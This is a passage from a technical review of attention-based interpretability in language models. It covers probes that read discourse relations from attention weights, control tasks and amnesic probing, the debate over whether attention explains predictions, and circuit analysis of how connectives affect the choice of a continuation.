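| Probe on Llama-3.1-70B | 56.1% |
| Probe on Phi-4 (15 billion parameters) | 51.6% |
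| Probe on Llama-3.2-3B | 49.1% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.0% |
| Probe on BLOOM-560m | 38.1% |
| DisCoDisCo, one model for all the data | 47.9% |
| DisCoDisCo, one model per dataset | 65.7% |

DisCoDisCo, which won the 2021 competition, takes the two spans as text and fine-tunes a whole pretrained encoder for the task. A small classifier with only attention weights as input scored 10 points higher than the jointly trained version of DisCoDisCo. But joint training lowered DisCoDisCo's score by almost 18 points compared with training a separate model for each dataset, and the separate models beat every probe on average.

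A better system can learn from all the datasets together. The winner of the 2025 competition, which averaged 71%, was a single fine-tuned decoder-only model with just under 4 billion parameters. The labels and some of the data had changed by then, so we can't use this result to measure exactly how far the probes were from the best possible score, but it suggests that 47.9% was easy to beat.

Accuracy rose steadily with model size in both the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger models tend to have more heads, which give the probe more inputs, so the rise may not mean that each head carries more information about discourse. The number of heads is a weaker explanation for differences between models of similar size. The probe reached 43.8% on the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM and 52.1% on the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23.

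Eichin and colleagues attribute part of the difference between models to multilingual training. Phi-4, which officially supports only English, scored 3 points lower than Qwen2.5-14B. But the evidence is mixed, because the Llama 3 probes did much better than the BLOOM probes even though both models officially support 54% of the benchmark's languages.

The 2023 data also had a flaw that could raise some scores. PDTB and the main English RST dataset cover many of the same newspaper articles, and Braud and colleagues found that test articles from one appeared in the training data of the other. They changed the split for 2025 to fix this. A probe trained on all the 2023 datasets could have learned from test articles labeled under the other scheme. The overlap affects only two of the 26 datasets, so it can't account for much of the average.

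### Transfer between languages

For most languages, the Aya-23-35B probe did at least as well after training on all 13 languages as after training on the test language alone. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points for Turkish, 2 for Mandarin and 1.7 for French. Training on related languages helped too, with gains of 6.5 points for Spanish and 3.1 for Italian, which have little data of their own.

Thai was an exception, because joint training lowered accuracy there by 3.2 points. Eichin and colleagues point out that the Thai dataset is fairly large, contains only news and marks only relations with an explicit connective. The joint probe still had its best result on Thai, at 83.4%, and its worst on Basque, at 39.3%. Basque is unrelated to the other languages, and Aya-23-35B doesn't officially support it. The Thai dataset seems to be easy for other systems too, and the Basque dataset hard. The winner in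 2025 scored 97% on Thai and 50% on Basque.

In the hardest test, the probe trained only on English data. It still classified 49% of the Spanish relations correctly, 48.2% of the Portuguese and 45.3% of the French. The probe trained on all languages reached 50.7% on the French dataset, so most of that accuracy did not depend on French training examples.

The same heads must therefore respond in somewhat similar ways in different languages, since the probe has no other input, but it is less certain what they respond to. Eichin and colleagues take the result as evidence that the models have general representations of discourse that are shared between languages. But Attribution in many languages commonly takes the form of a short clause that names a speaker, followed by a long clause with the content. If a probe learned to recognise span lengths in English, that would also help it in Spanish.

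### Accuracy by layer

Eichin and colleagues also trained probes on one layer at a time. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers of Aya-23-35B and levelled off at around layers 10 to 15 of 40. It then fell by about 5 to 10% in later layers for the Germanic, Romance and wider Indo-European groups. The drop was almost 50% for Turkish and Thai, though accuracy for these two languages partly recovered in the final layers.

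They conclude that the middle layers represent discourse most similarly across languages, and that the last layers add language-specific features. This agrees with other research suggesting that multilingual models do much of their processing in a shared internal space. But the layer probes used only attention weights, so a decline after layer 15 shows only that relations are harder to recognise from where the later heads attend. The hidden states at those layers could still contain the information.

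Accuracy also differed by class. Structuring and the topic-management classes were relatively easy throughout and peaked around layers 5 to 15. Within the causal-argumentative group, Adversative and Enablement had the highest accuracy, peaking around layers 10 to 20, while Explanation and Evaluation stayed low at every layer. Wording may be the reason. Writers often mark contrasts with "but" or "although" and purposes with "to" or "in order to", but readers more often have to infer that one sentence explains another.

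### Which relations the probe confused

Elaboration was the most common class, and the probe often confused it with Framing and Explanation. The three relations are hard to tell apart. For example, a sentence about Bob's long morning could be further detail about Bob, background to his hunger, or the reason for it. Annotators decide partly by judging what the writer wanted to achieve, and the text may contain little evidence of that.

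The probe also labeled most Comparison examples as Adversative. In the unified set, Comparison is for similarities and Adversative is for differences, but Eichin and colleagues examined the errors and found that some of the original datasets do not separate the two. In these cases, the label may be wrong and the probe's prediction reasonable. The error rate therefore reflects inconsistencies between annotation schemes as well as limits of the probe.

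### Attention inside a single span

To find out which weights mattered, Eichin and colleagues trained some probes only on attention between the spans and others only on attention within them. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | Between spans | Within spans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-35B | 53.7% | 45.5% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.8% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 54.3% | 39.9% | 56.0% |
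| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4% | 38.3% | 50.3% |

Attention between the spans was more informative than attention within them in all 23 models, although it supplies only one number per head instead of two. Combining both kinds of attention was best in every model. With only attention between the spans, Qwen2.5-72B would have come first instead of Aya-23-35B, so Aya's lead depends on attention within the spans.

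Attention within a single span can help predict the relation between two spans, which seems odd at first. Using only weights that never connect the spans, the Aya-23-35B probe reached 45.5%, not far below the jointly trained DisCoDisCo, which had access to the full text of both.

The causal mask is part of the explanation. It prevents the attention weights within the earlier span from depending on the later span, so anything the probe learns from $d_1$ must come from the earlier span or the text before it. That text can contain a lot of information about the relation. After "If it rains tomorrow", the relation is very likely a condition, and after "The minister said", the next clause is probably what the minister said. A head that responds to "if" or to verbs of speech would make these cases recognisable before the second span begins.

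Attention within the later span is more ambiguous. Heads in earlier layers may have already brought information about Bob's hunger into that span, which can change the attention between "he" and "eats". The weights in $d_2$ could therefore reflect the relation itself, but they could also reflect the grammatical form of the clause or, if the annotation includes it in the span, a connective at the start.

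Eichin and colleagues always used $d_1$ and $d_2$ together, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities. Training a probe on $d_1$ alone would measure how well the earlier span predicts the relation. Running the model on the later span by itself and comparing the resulting $d_2$ with the original would show how much the earlier text contributes to $d_2$.

Attention between the spans also depends on whether they are adjacent, so it doesn't measure the relation alone. When the spans are adjacent, a previous-token head gives a large $c$, because it attends from the first token of the later span to the last token of the earlier one. When other text separates the spans, the head gives a small $c$. The probe could therefore use $c$ from this one head to detect adjacency, which would help it if some relations are more common between adjacent spans than others.

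Span length also affects the maxima, because each is taken over all the pairs of tokens in its block, and longer spans contain more pairs. Two 5-token spans have 25 possible links between them, while two 20-token spans have 400. Eichin and colleagues tried averages in place of maxima, which lowered accuracy for Aya-23-35B from 58.2% to 54.2%. Using both gave 58.4%. Averages also depend on length, because each row of weights is spread over more positions in a longer text.

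### The missing baselines

To interpret an accuracy of 58.2%, we need to know how well a probe could do without any information about how the spans relate. Guessing evenly among 17 classes would be right 5.9% of the time, but this baseline is too low when some classes are much more common than others. Eichin and colleagues do not report the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent class, or of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the spans or only the connective.

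Another shortcut is to identify which dataset a text comes from. For example, PDTB annotators do not treat attribution as a discourse relation, so a probe that recognises PDTB-style text can rule out that class. Heads that respond to language or genre could help the probe identify the dataset and favour its common labels. A useful baseline would therefore predict each dataset's most frequent class.

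A model with random weights would also be a good comparison, as in Huber and Carenini's study. Its attention patterns still depend on span length and on which words occur, but not on anything learned. If a probe on such a model reached 40%, only the other 18 points of the best model's 58.2% accuracy would be due to training. The BLOOM models' low scores partly address this concern. The probes used the same documents and spans for every model, yet accuracy ranged from 38.1 to 58.2%, so cues equally available from any model's attention can't fully explain the best results.

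Separate scores for explicit and implicit relations would also help, because it is unclear how well the probe recognises the implicit relations in the other datasets. Its high accuracy on Thai, where every relation has a connective, shows that it can do well when a word signals the relation.

### Attention at the word "again"

Later studies of decoder-only models have examined attention between sentences with smaller, more controlled sets of texts. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, used short Dutch stories that end with someone doing something "again". In one, Megan eats one piece of fruit and declines another, and the last sentence states that the next morning she again ate an apple. "Again" makes sense only if the first piece was an apple:

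| Megan ate | She did not eat | "Again ate an apple" |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow apple | A green apple | Coherent |
| A yellow apple | A green pear | Coherent |
| A yellow pear | A green apple | Incoherent, but can seem coherent |
| A yellow pear | A green pear | Incoherent |

Human readers sometimes miss that the third version doesn't make sense because it has already mentioned an apple. Takmaz and colleagues tested whether language models make the same mistake, using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. For all the models they tested on these stories, the surprisal of "apple" rose from the top row of the table to the bottom. The earlier mention of an apple in the third row made the word less surprising even though the story didn't make sense.

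They then measured how widely each head spread its attention at the word "again". After removing the weight that "again" gives to itself and rescaling the others to sum to 1, they computed the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{j} a_{j} \log_2 a_{j}.$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if a head attends to a single word and 3 if it divides its attention evenly among eight words. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, the heads whose entropy differed most between the third and fourth versions were mostly in the later half of the layers. In EuroLLM, a larger multilingual model, the strongest differences were in the middle layers.

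Takmaz and colleagues set the value vectors of the 25 heads that differed most in the Dutch GPT-2 to zero. This changed the surprisal of "apple" in the first three versions but not in the fourth. Zeroing the same heads had a similar effect in a second set of stories with two characters. They conclude that these heads track the links that "again" depends on, including the misleading one.

Word order suggests another explanation for the difference in entropy. "Again" comes before "apple" in the Dutch sentence, so when the model computes attention at "again", it has no information about which fruit will follow. The text is not yet incoherent at that point, so incoherence can't explain the difference. Up to there, the third and fourth versions differ only in whether the story mentions two kinds of fruit or one.

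The ablation result would also follow if some of these heads simply make earlier words more likely to appear again. Removing the heads had an effect in the first three versions, where the word "apple" occurs earlier, but not in the fourth, where it doesn't. Copying doesn't explain all the results, though, because in a third set of stories, built around "too" instead of "again", removing the same heads changed the surprisal in all four versions. Takmaz and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may partly depend on the particular word.

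### Heads that focus on particular sentences

*Thought Anchors* (2025) looks at longer texts, the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer. It describes "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. To find them, the researchers measured, for each head, how much attention each sentence received from later text. They then calculated the kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few are far larger than the rest. Some heads had high kurtosis across many reasoning texts.

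The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis usually attended to the same sentences, although even randomly chosen heads had an average correlation of 0.45. Removing receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy more than removing random heads did, so the receiver heads' attention seems to matter for the reasoning.

This method needs no annotated relations, so it is easy to apply to new kinds of text. But without annotations, we can't use it to identify what the relation is. A later step may attend to an earlier sentence because the step follows from that sentence, corrects it or merely repeats a number from it.

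## Readable information and used information

Eichin and colleagues trained a probe that often recognises discourse relations from attention weights, so the weights must contain information related to those relations. Two further claims, that the model uses this information and that the attention pattern explains the model's output, each need their own evidence.

Suppose that only two heads at "he" attend to the connective in "Bob is hungry, so he" and "Bob is hungry, but he".

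| Head | Weight on "so" | Weight on "but" | What the head adds at "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | Nothing |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | A different vector for each connective |

A probe could tell the prompts apart from head A's attention weights, but head A adds nothing to the model's computation because its OV circuit maps everything it reads to zero. Head B carries the connective's influence on the next word, yet its attention weight on the connective is the same in both prompts. A researcher who relied on the probe would therefore pick the wrong head. Head B's attention pattern wouldn't explain the output either, since it shows that the head read the connective but not why "but" leads to a different continuation.

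### Control tasks

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising its training task, even if the values it reads contain little information about the property being probed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a recurrent language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence.

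In Hewitt and Liang's control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in all contexts, so "canteen" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
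|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. However, the one with 1,000 hidden units learns random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy and makes memorising harder. The discourse probe has 512 hidden units, so a smaller one would be worth testing.

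Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can read word identity more easily from the first layer and use it as a shortcut. Similarly, the layers where the discourse probe did best may just be the ones where attention weights make connectives easiest to recognise.

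Other researchers dispute how much selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word a fixed tag. "Love", for example, is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method, which trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.5% on a control task. Selectivity would rank it worst of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way.

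### A control for span length and connectives

Random labels guard against memorising but not against shortcuts. A discourse probe that detected only whether the connective is "but" or "so" would do well on real relations and badly if every example had a random label, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property, but this probe's high selectivity would show only that the representation encodes the connective.

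A better control preserves the shortcut a probe might use but removes any other relationship between the hidden states and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether activation patching with a particular hidden state will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among hidden states from the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn at which positions patches tend to succeed, but nothing about individual states. All 50 of the main probes beat this control.

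For discourse, the shuffling would have to be among relations with the same connective, similar span lengths, the same distance between spans and the same source dataset. The word "since" is useful here because it can signal either time or cause:

- Since Bob left home, he has been hungry.
- Since Bob was hungry, he left home.

Suppose a group contains 100 such relations, 60 causal and 40 temporal. After shuffling, a probe can learn that "since" is usually causal, which would make it right about 60% of the time. If a probe trained on the real labels also scores 60%, it has learned nothing beyond the connective and the other matched features. A score of 75% would mean the attention weights contain additional information. That information could still be a simple cue, such as the tense of a verb, so researchers would have to decide which cues count as part of the relation and which to match.

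Implicit relations need the same control without the connective.

### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's hidden states:

1. Train a linear classifier to read the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relied on.
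3. Repeat with new classifiers until they do barely better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered hidden states to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

Any large change to the hidden states might lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows three of the six properties they tested at BERT's last layer. Accuracy before any removal is 94% because in this version of the test BERT sees the word it has to predict.

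| | Part of speech | Start of a phrase | Grammatical relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common label | 31.8% | 59.3% | 11.4% |
| Probe | 92.3% | 85.1% | 76.0% |
| Word prediction, unaltered | 94.1% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Word prediction, property removed | 61.9% | 94.2% | 7.1% |
| Word prediction, random directions removed | 89.7% | 93.8% | 12.3% |

The probe predicted where phrases start fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across all six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

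The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses them, but they had to remove 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random hurt word prediction nearly as much. When they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, compared with 97.3% for parts of speech, so the removal had evidently taken out other information too.

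A null result applies only to the layer from which the property was removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they masked the words to be predicted, removing phrase starts from some middle layers slightly worsened its predictions. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers might still recover the property from what is left.

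### A removal test for attention weights

Amnesic probing doesn't carry over directly to the discourse probe, because the probe's input is a summary that researchers computed from the attention patterns, and the model never uses that summary. Removing a direction from the summary would affect the probe but not the model's output. A removal test has to change the attention weights inside the model and rerun the rest of the computation.

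One way to test whether the model needs the difference between its attention patterns for the "so" and "but" prompts would be to average each head's two patterns and use the average in both runs. The rows would still sum to 1, and a probe could no longer tell the prompts apart by their attention weights, but the value vectors could still differ. If the model still chose suitable endings, it did not need the difference between the patterns, even though it must have used the connective. The control would be random changes of about the same size to the patterns.

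The prompts have the same number of tokens, so span length can't affect this test, but the connective can. Some heads may attend more to "but" than to "so" whatever the sentences mean, and averaging would remove that difference too. Pairs like the two "since" sentences would be better if researchers could match them token by token.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that when two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect. Heads often overlap in this way, so a researcher who removes a relation from one head at a time could wrongly conclude from null results that the model doesn't use it.

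### The argument that attention is not explanation

Before decoder-only models became dominant, researchers often highlighted the words with the highest attention weights and presented them as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against this practice:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered.
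2. If they explain it, different weights should lead to a different prediction. When they don't, the alternative weights are an equally good explanation.
3. In practice, neither condition holds reliably.
4. So attention weights do not, in general, explain predictions.

The main models were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions. A single attention layer then mixed the hidden states, and the output layer used the mixture to classify the text or answer a question about it.

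To test the first premise, they compared attention weights with two measures of importance, one based on gradients and one on deleting each word in turn. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. The two importance measures agreed more with each other than with attention.

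For a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that mixing between words causes part of the problem. Such mixing also affects a transformer's hidden states after the first layer.

A negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" illustrates the second premise. The trained model attended strongly to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be the word responsible for the prediction.

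### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results. They reject the argument from alternative weights, for two reasons.

A model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, and left the other parameters unchanged. They did not show that any trained model would attend to the word "was" across a whole dataset and still classify reviews correctly.

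A prediction can also have more than one explanation. A two-class classifier reduces a review of about 179 tokens to a single number, so many sets of attention weights can give the same result. In Jain and Wallace's results, shuffling the weights had a larger effect on questions about news articles, where the model had to choose among many names. Next-token prediction has tens of thousands of possible outputs, so fewer sets of weights may give the same prediction there too.

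Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested giving every word equal weight. On one news dataset this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960. A model that barely needs attention can't show whether attention explains predictions, so they dropped both news datasets. They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On some texts the attention weights already varied a great deal between these models, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found less remarkable.

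In another test, they fixed the attention weights in a simple network that saw each word without its context. If the original recurrent model's weights reflect something real about the words, they should help this network too. They compared those weights with the weights of an adversary, a model trained to make the same predictions as the original while attending differently. The table gives F1 scores on two sets of medical records and two of film reviews.

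| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three of the datasets, so they were not arbitrary there. On the anaemia records, however, the adversary's weights worked just as well, so Jain and Wallace's objection seems to stand for that dataset.

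Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Attention often fails if an explanation must identify the one set of words responsible, but it sometimes succeeds if the explanation only has to give a useful account of which words the model drew on. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradient-based ones. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, combine attention with gradients by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it, so a large weight that has no effect on the output gets a score of zero.

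None of these experiments used a decoder-only language model. In the recurrent classifiers, one set of attention weights fed directly into the output. A decoder-only model has hundreds of attention patterns, and changing one in an early layer changes the hidden states that later heads use to compute their own. The results are a good reason for caution about attention patterns in such models, but they don't show how often those patterns are misleading.

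### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help decoder-only models keep track of earlier text, and whether more attention to these tokens would help further. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers.

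With the largest constant, they report that average attention to function words rose by 16 to 24%. The results were:

| Model | Sample | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 random seeds, 100 texts | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 seeds | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 seeds | Harm of up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 seeds, 50 texts | Average gain of 1.6 points at distances of 10–30 tokens, average loss of 0.3 at 40–90 |

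Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it. In their view, function words matter because of the information in their hidden states, and directing more attention to them adds little. They caution that two seeds are too few for firm conclusions about the LLaMA models, and that changing every head uniformly could hide benefits in a few specialised ones. They also acknowledge that they verified the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so at 40 to 90 tokens an attention sink, for example, might have absorbed the change.

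The reported rise of 16 to 24% in the attention weights on function words is also surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens whose scores are unchanged. In a single head, the rise would be this small only if function words already received about 80% of the attention. OPT's starting value of 0.0113 matches the average for all tokens at that distance in another of the paper's experiments, so the reported rise may be an average that includes other words.

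More seriously, Dangal and Shakya don't define the outcome they measured in this test. They express the effects as changes in "degradation", but their only formula for degradation compares attention weights at different distances. If they used that formula here, the table describes changes in attention and doesn't measure the quality of predictions.

In their last experiment, Dangal and Shakya measured behaviour directly. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. The researchers take this as evidence that the decline of attention with distance doesn't determine retrieval. But attention declined more steeply in LLaMA, which also retrieved less well, so this comparison fits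 the idea they reject. Their view has stronger support from another result: both models did better at longer distances, where average attention was lower. Even that evidence is uncertain, because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

The study has little direct bearing on discourse relations. Its list of function words leaves out "but", "so" and "because", though it includes "to" and "as", which can mark purpose or cause.

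### Many attention patterns for one task

There is also a mathematical reason why an attention pattern may fail to show how a model solves a task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied strings of balanced brackets, such as "[()]", in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. After "[()", the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because "[" is the last bracket still open. A program would normally solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to a list and removing the latest one when it closes. The attention pattern that matches this method puts most of its weight on the last bracket still open.

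Wen and colleagues asked what a transformer with two layers needs in order to predict brackets perfectly in strings of any length. They assumed that the first layer works out each bracket's type and how deeply it is nested, and nothing else. They proved that, under some technical conditions, the second layer's attention must then satisfy a balance condition. In plain terms, a pair of brackets that has already closed must have no net effect on what attention adds. With $f(x)$ for the vector that the OV circuit produces, and leaving out a constant that normalisation removes, this means

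$$a_{i(}\, f(x_{(}) + a_{i)}\, f(x_{)}) = 0.$$

The proof uses inputs with the same closed pair inserted many times. If the pair's two contributions didn't cancel, they would add up until they outweighed everything else. The output would then hardly depend on which bracket was still open, and the model would make mistakes.

Very different attention patterns can meet this condition. Here are two invented ones for the last position of "[()":

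| Start token | [ | ( | ) | Vector from ( | Vector from ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $v$ | $-v$ |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | $v$ | $-3v$ |

In both rows the closed pair contributes zero, so only the start token and "[" affect the result. The first pattern shows no structure, while the second looks like a stack. The condition does require the ratio between the two weights to stay the same wherever a later closing bracket reads them, because the vectors don't change.

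Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can generate balanced brackets of any length even if every head always spreads its attention evenly. The value vectors cancel the closed pairs, and the MLP computes which of the remaining brackets comes next. Such models reached above 99% accuracy when trained.

Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. On one test string, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. Fixing the first layer's output in advance reduced the difference to 0.24, so restricting the model can make its patterns more consistent.

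Clear attention patterns can also mislead. Some models trained only to copy their input had heads that attended only to closing brackets. This pattern looks meaningful, but it doesn't help with copying, which a model can do through the residual stream alone.

### From brackets to large models

Wen and colleagues argue that their result extends to larger transformers, since extra layers can pass their input on unchanged. They are right about what is possible, because a larger model has at least as many ways to solve the task. Its attention pattern alone therefore can't prove which one it uses.

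The theorem covers perfect prediction in a language with a complete and simple rule, and the trained models were tiny, so it doesn't follow that large language models usually have uninformative attention patterns. Natural language has no such rule, and training on it may favour some solutions over others. Induction heads, for instance, appear in many models and attend where their function would suggest. Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict research that works out the circuits of a particular model.

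One can instead measure how much a model violates the balance condition. The models tested did much worse on strings about 16 times longer than those in training, and the ones that violated the condition most tended to do worst. Adding a training penalty that reduced the violations improved accuracy on long strings. Checking the condition requires the value vectors as well as the attention weights, as does measuring a token's contribution to a head.

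The discourse probe was less accurate on BLOOM than on an Aya model of similar size. BLOOM may be worse at processing discourse relations, or it may process them with attention patterns that change little from one relation to another. A probe that uses only attention weights can't distinguish these possibilities.

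## Causal tests of discourse processing

Miao and Kan intervened inside a model to test how it uses labelled discourse relations. Three other groups have studied related abilities: linking the word "again" to an earlier event, following a chain of reasoning, and tracking what characters in a story know.

### A choice between two endings

In Miao and Kan's "Bob is hungry" task, the prompt contains both canteen endings, then an instruction to choose one, then the first span and the connective. They built 27,754 pairs of such prompts from texts already annotated under PDTB, RST or SDRT. One ending came from the original text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the other to fit a different connective.

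The experiment used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each and could not do the task at first. After some training on the prompt format, the model chose correctly on 46% of the prompts with the original connective and 58% of those with the new one. Further training on separate examples of the task raised both figures to 80%. The experiment therefore shows how a model can handle connectives after being trained on this exact choice, and GPT-2 without that training may work differently.

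The generated endings may also reveal the correct answer by their wording alone. Miao and Kan instructed GPT-4o-mini to make each relation as obvious as possible and suggested negation for contrasts. In one example, some union supervisors got a 20% pay rise, and the ending for "but" is that most other employees did not get one. A model that has learned to match "but" with "not" could choose this ending without using the first span. Measuring accuracy with the first span removed would show how large this effect is.

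### Edge attribution patching

Miao and Kan wanted to find the connections through which the connective changes the model's choice. They treat each head and each MLP as a component. An edge runs from the output of one component, through the residual stream, to the input of a later one. Patching an edge replaces only what the later component receives from the earlier one. If the model is processing the "but" prompt and the replacement comes from the "so" prompt, the effect of edge $e$ is

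$$g(e) = L\big(x_{\text{but}} \mid e = e_{\text{so}}\big) - L(x_{\text{but}}),$$

where $L$ is the logit of the ending that fits "so" minus the logit of the ending that fits "but".

GPT-2 medium has tens of thousands of edges, and testing each one would take a separate run. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$,

$$g(e) \approx \big(z_u^{\text{so}} - z_u^{\text{but}}\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(x_{\text{but}}).$$

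The first factor is the difference between the outputs of $u$ in the two runs. The second is the gradient, which measures how much $L$ changes for a small change in each number that $v$ receives. If the outputs differ by $(0.5, -1)$ and the gradient is $(2, 0.5)$, the estimate is $0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The whole calculation needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and Miao and Kan found it about a thousand times faster than patching edges one by one.

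The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, but the softmax in attention breaks this assumption. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to its query hardly moves the weight, so the gradient is close to zero. The full change from "but" to "so" might still shift the weight to a different token. The method can therefore miss edges that determine where heads attend. These errors affect only which edges are chosen, because Miao and Kan then patch the chosen edges and measure the actual result.

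### What 200 edges recover

For each relation, Miao and Kan averaged the estimates over 32 examples and ranked the edges by the size of their effect. They then patched the top edges and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta L_{\text{full}}},$$

which compares the preference for the original ending after patching with the full model's preference on the original prompt. On average across 13 PDTB relations, about 200 edges reached roughly 90%. That is about 0.2% of the model's connections. The same number of random edges achieved almost nothing.

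Miao and Kan also tried a circuit from the task Franco and Crovella used, in which the model names which of two people receives a drink. This circuit levelled off at about 50%, and Miao and Kan conclude that processing discourse requires separate skills.

The gap between the borrowed circuit and the discourse circuits is smaller than it looks, because scores start well below 0%. A score of 0% means the model has no preference between the endings, but before patching it prefers the wrong one. The trained model favoured the right ending by an average of 7.07 on original prompts and 6.59 on altered ones, so the starting point is around -93%. Measured from there, the borrowed circuit covers roughly three quarters of the distance to 100%, and the discourse circuits cover about 95%. For conjunction and equivalence, the borrowed circuit did about as well as the discourse circuits or better.

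One possible reason is that both tasks require a choice between two candidates already in the prompt. The borrowed circuit might be much less useful if the model had to write its own ending. However, the two kinds of circuit share only about 20 edges, so quite different connections can shift the same choice.

Circuits for different discourse relations overlap far more, sharing 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges. PDTB circuits also worked on the RST and SDRT data. With about 200 edges, they nearly matched circuits that Miao and Kan found directly on those data, but with 100 edges they reached only 50% on SDRT. Miao and Kan suggest that the model may represent relations in a way that the three annotation schemes share. But the prompts also share a format, and the same model wrote all their alternative endings, so some of the transfer may have nothing to do with discourse.

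### Heads, MLPs and the last position

Miao and Kan do not report how many of the 200 edges involve attention heads rather than only MLPs. They name four edges that were missing from a PDTB circuit when it failed on SDRT examples. One runs from the embedding to the first MLP, two run between MLPs, and one runs from a head in layer 19 to a head in layer 21. Even a full count would need to be compared with the proportion among all possible edges, more than nine in ten of which end at a head because each layer has 16 heads and one MLP.

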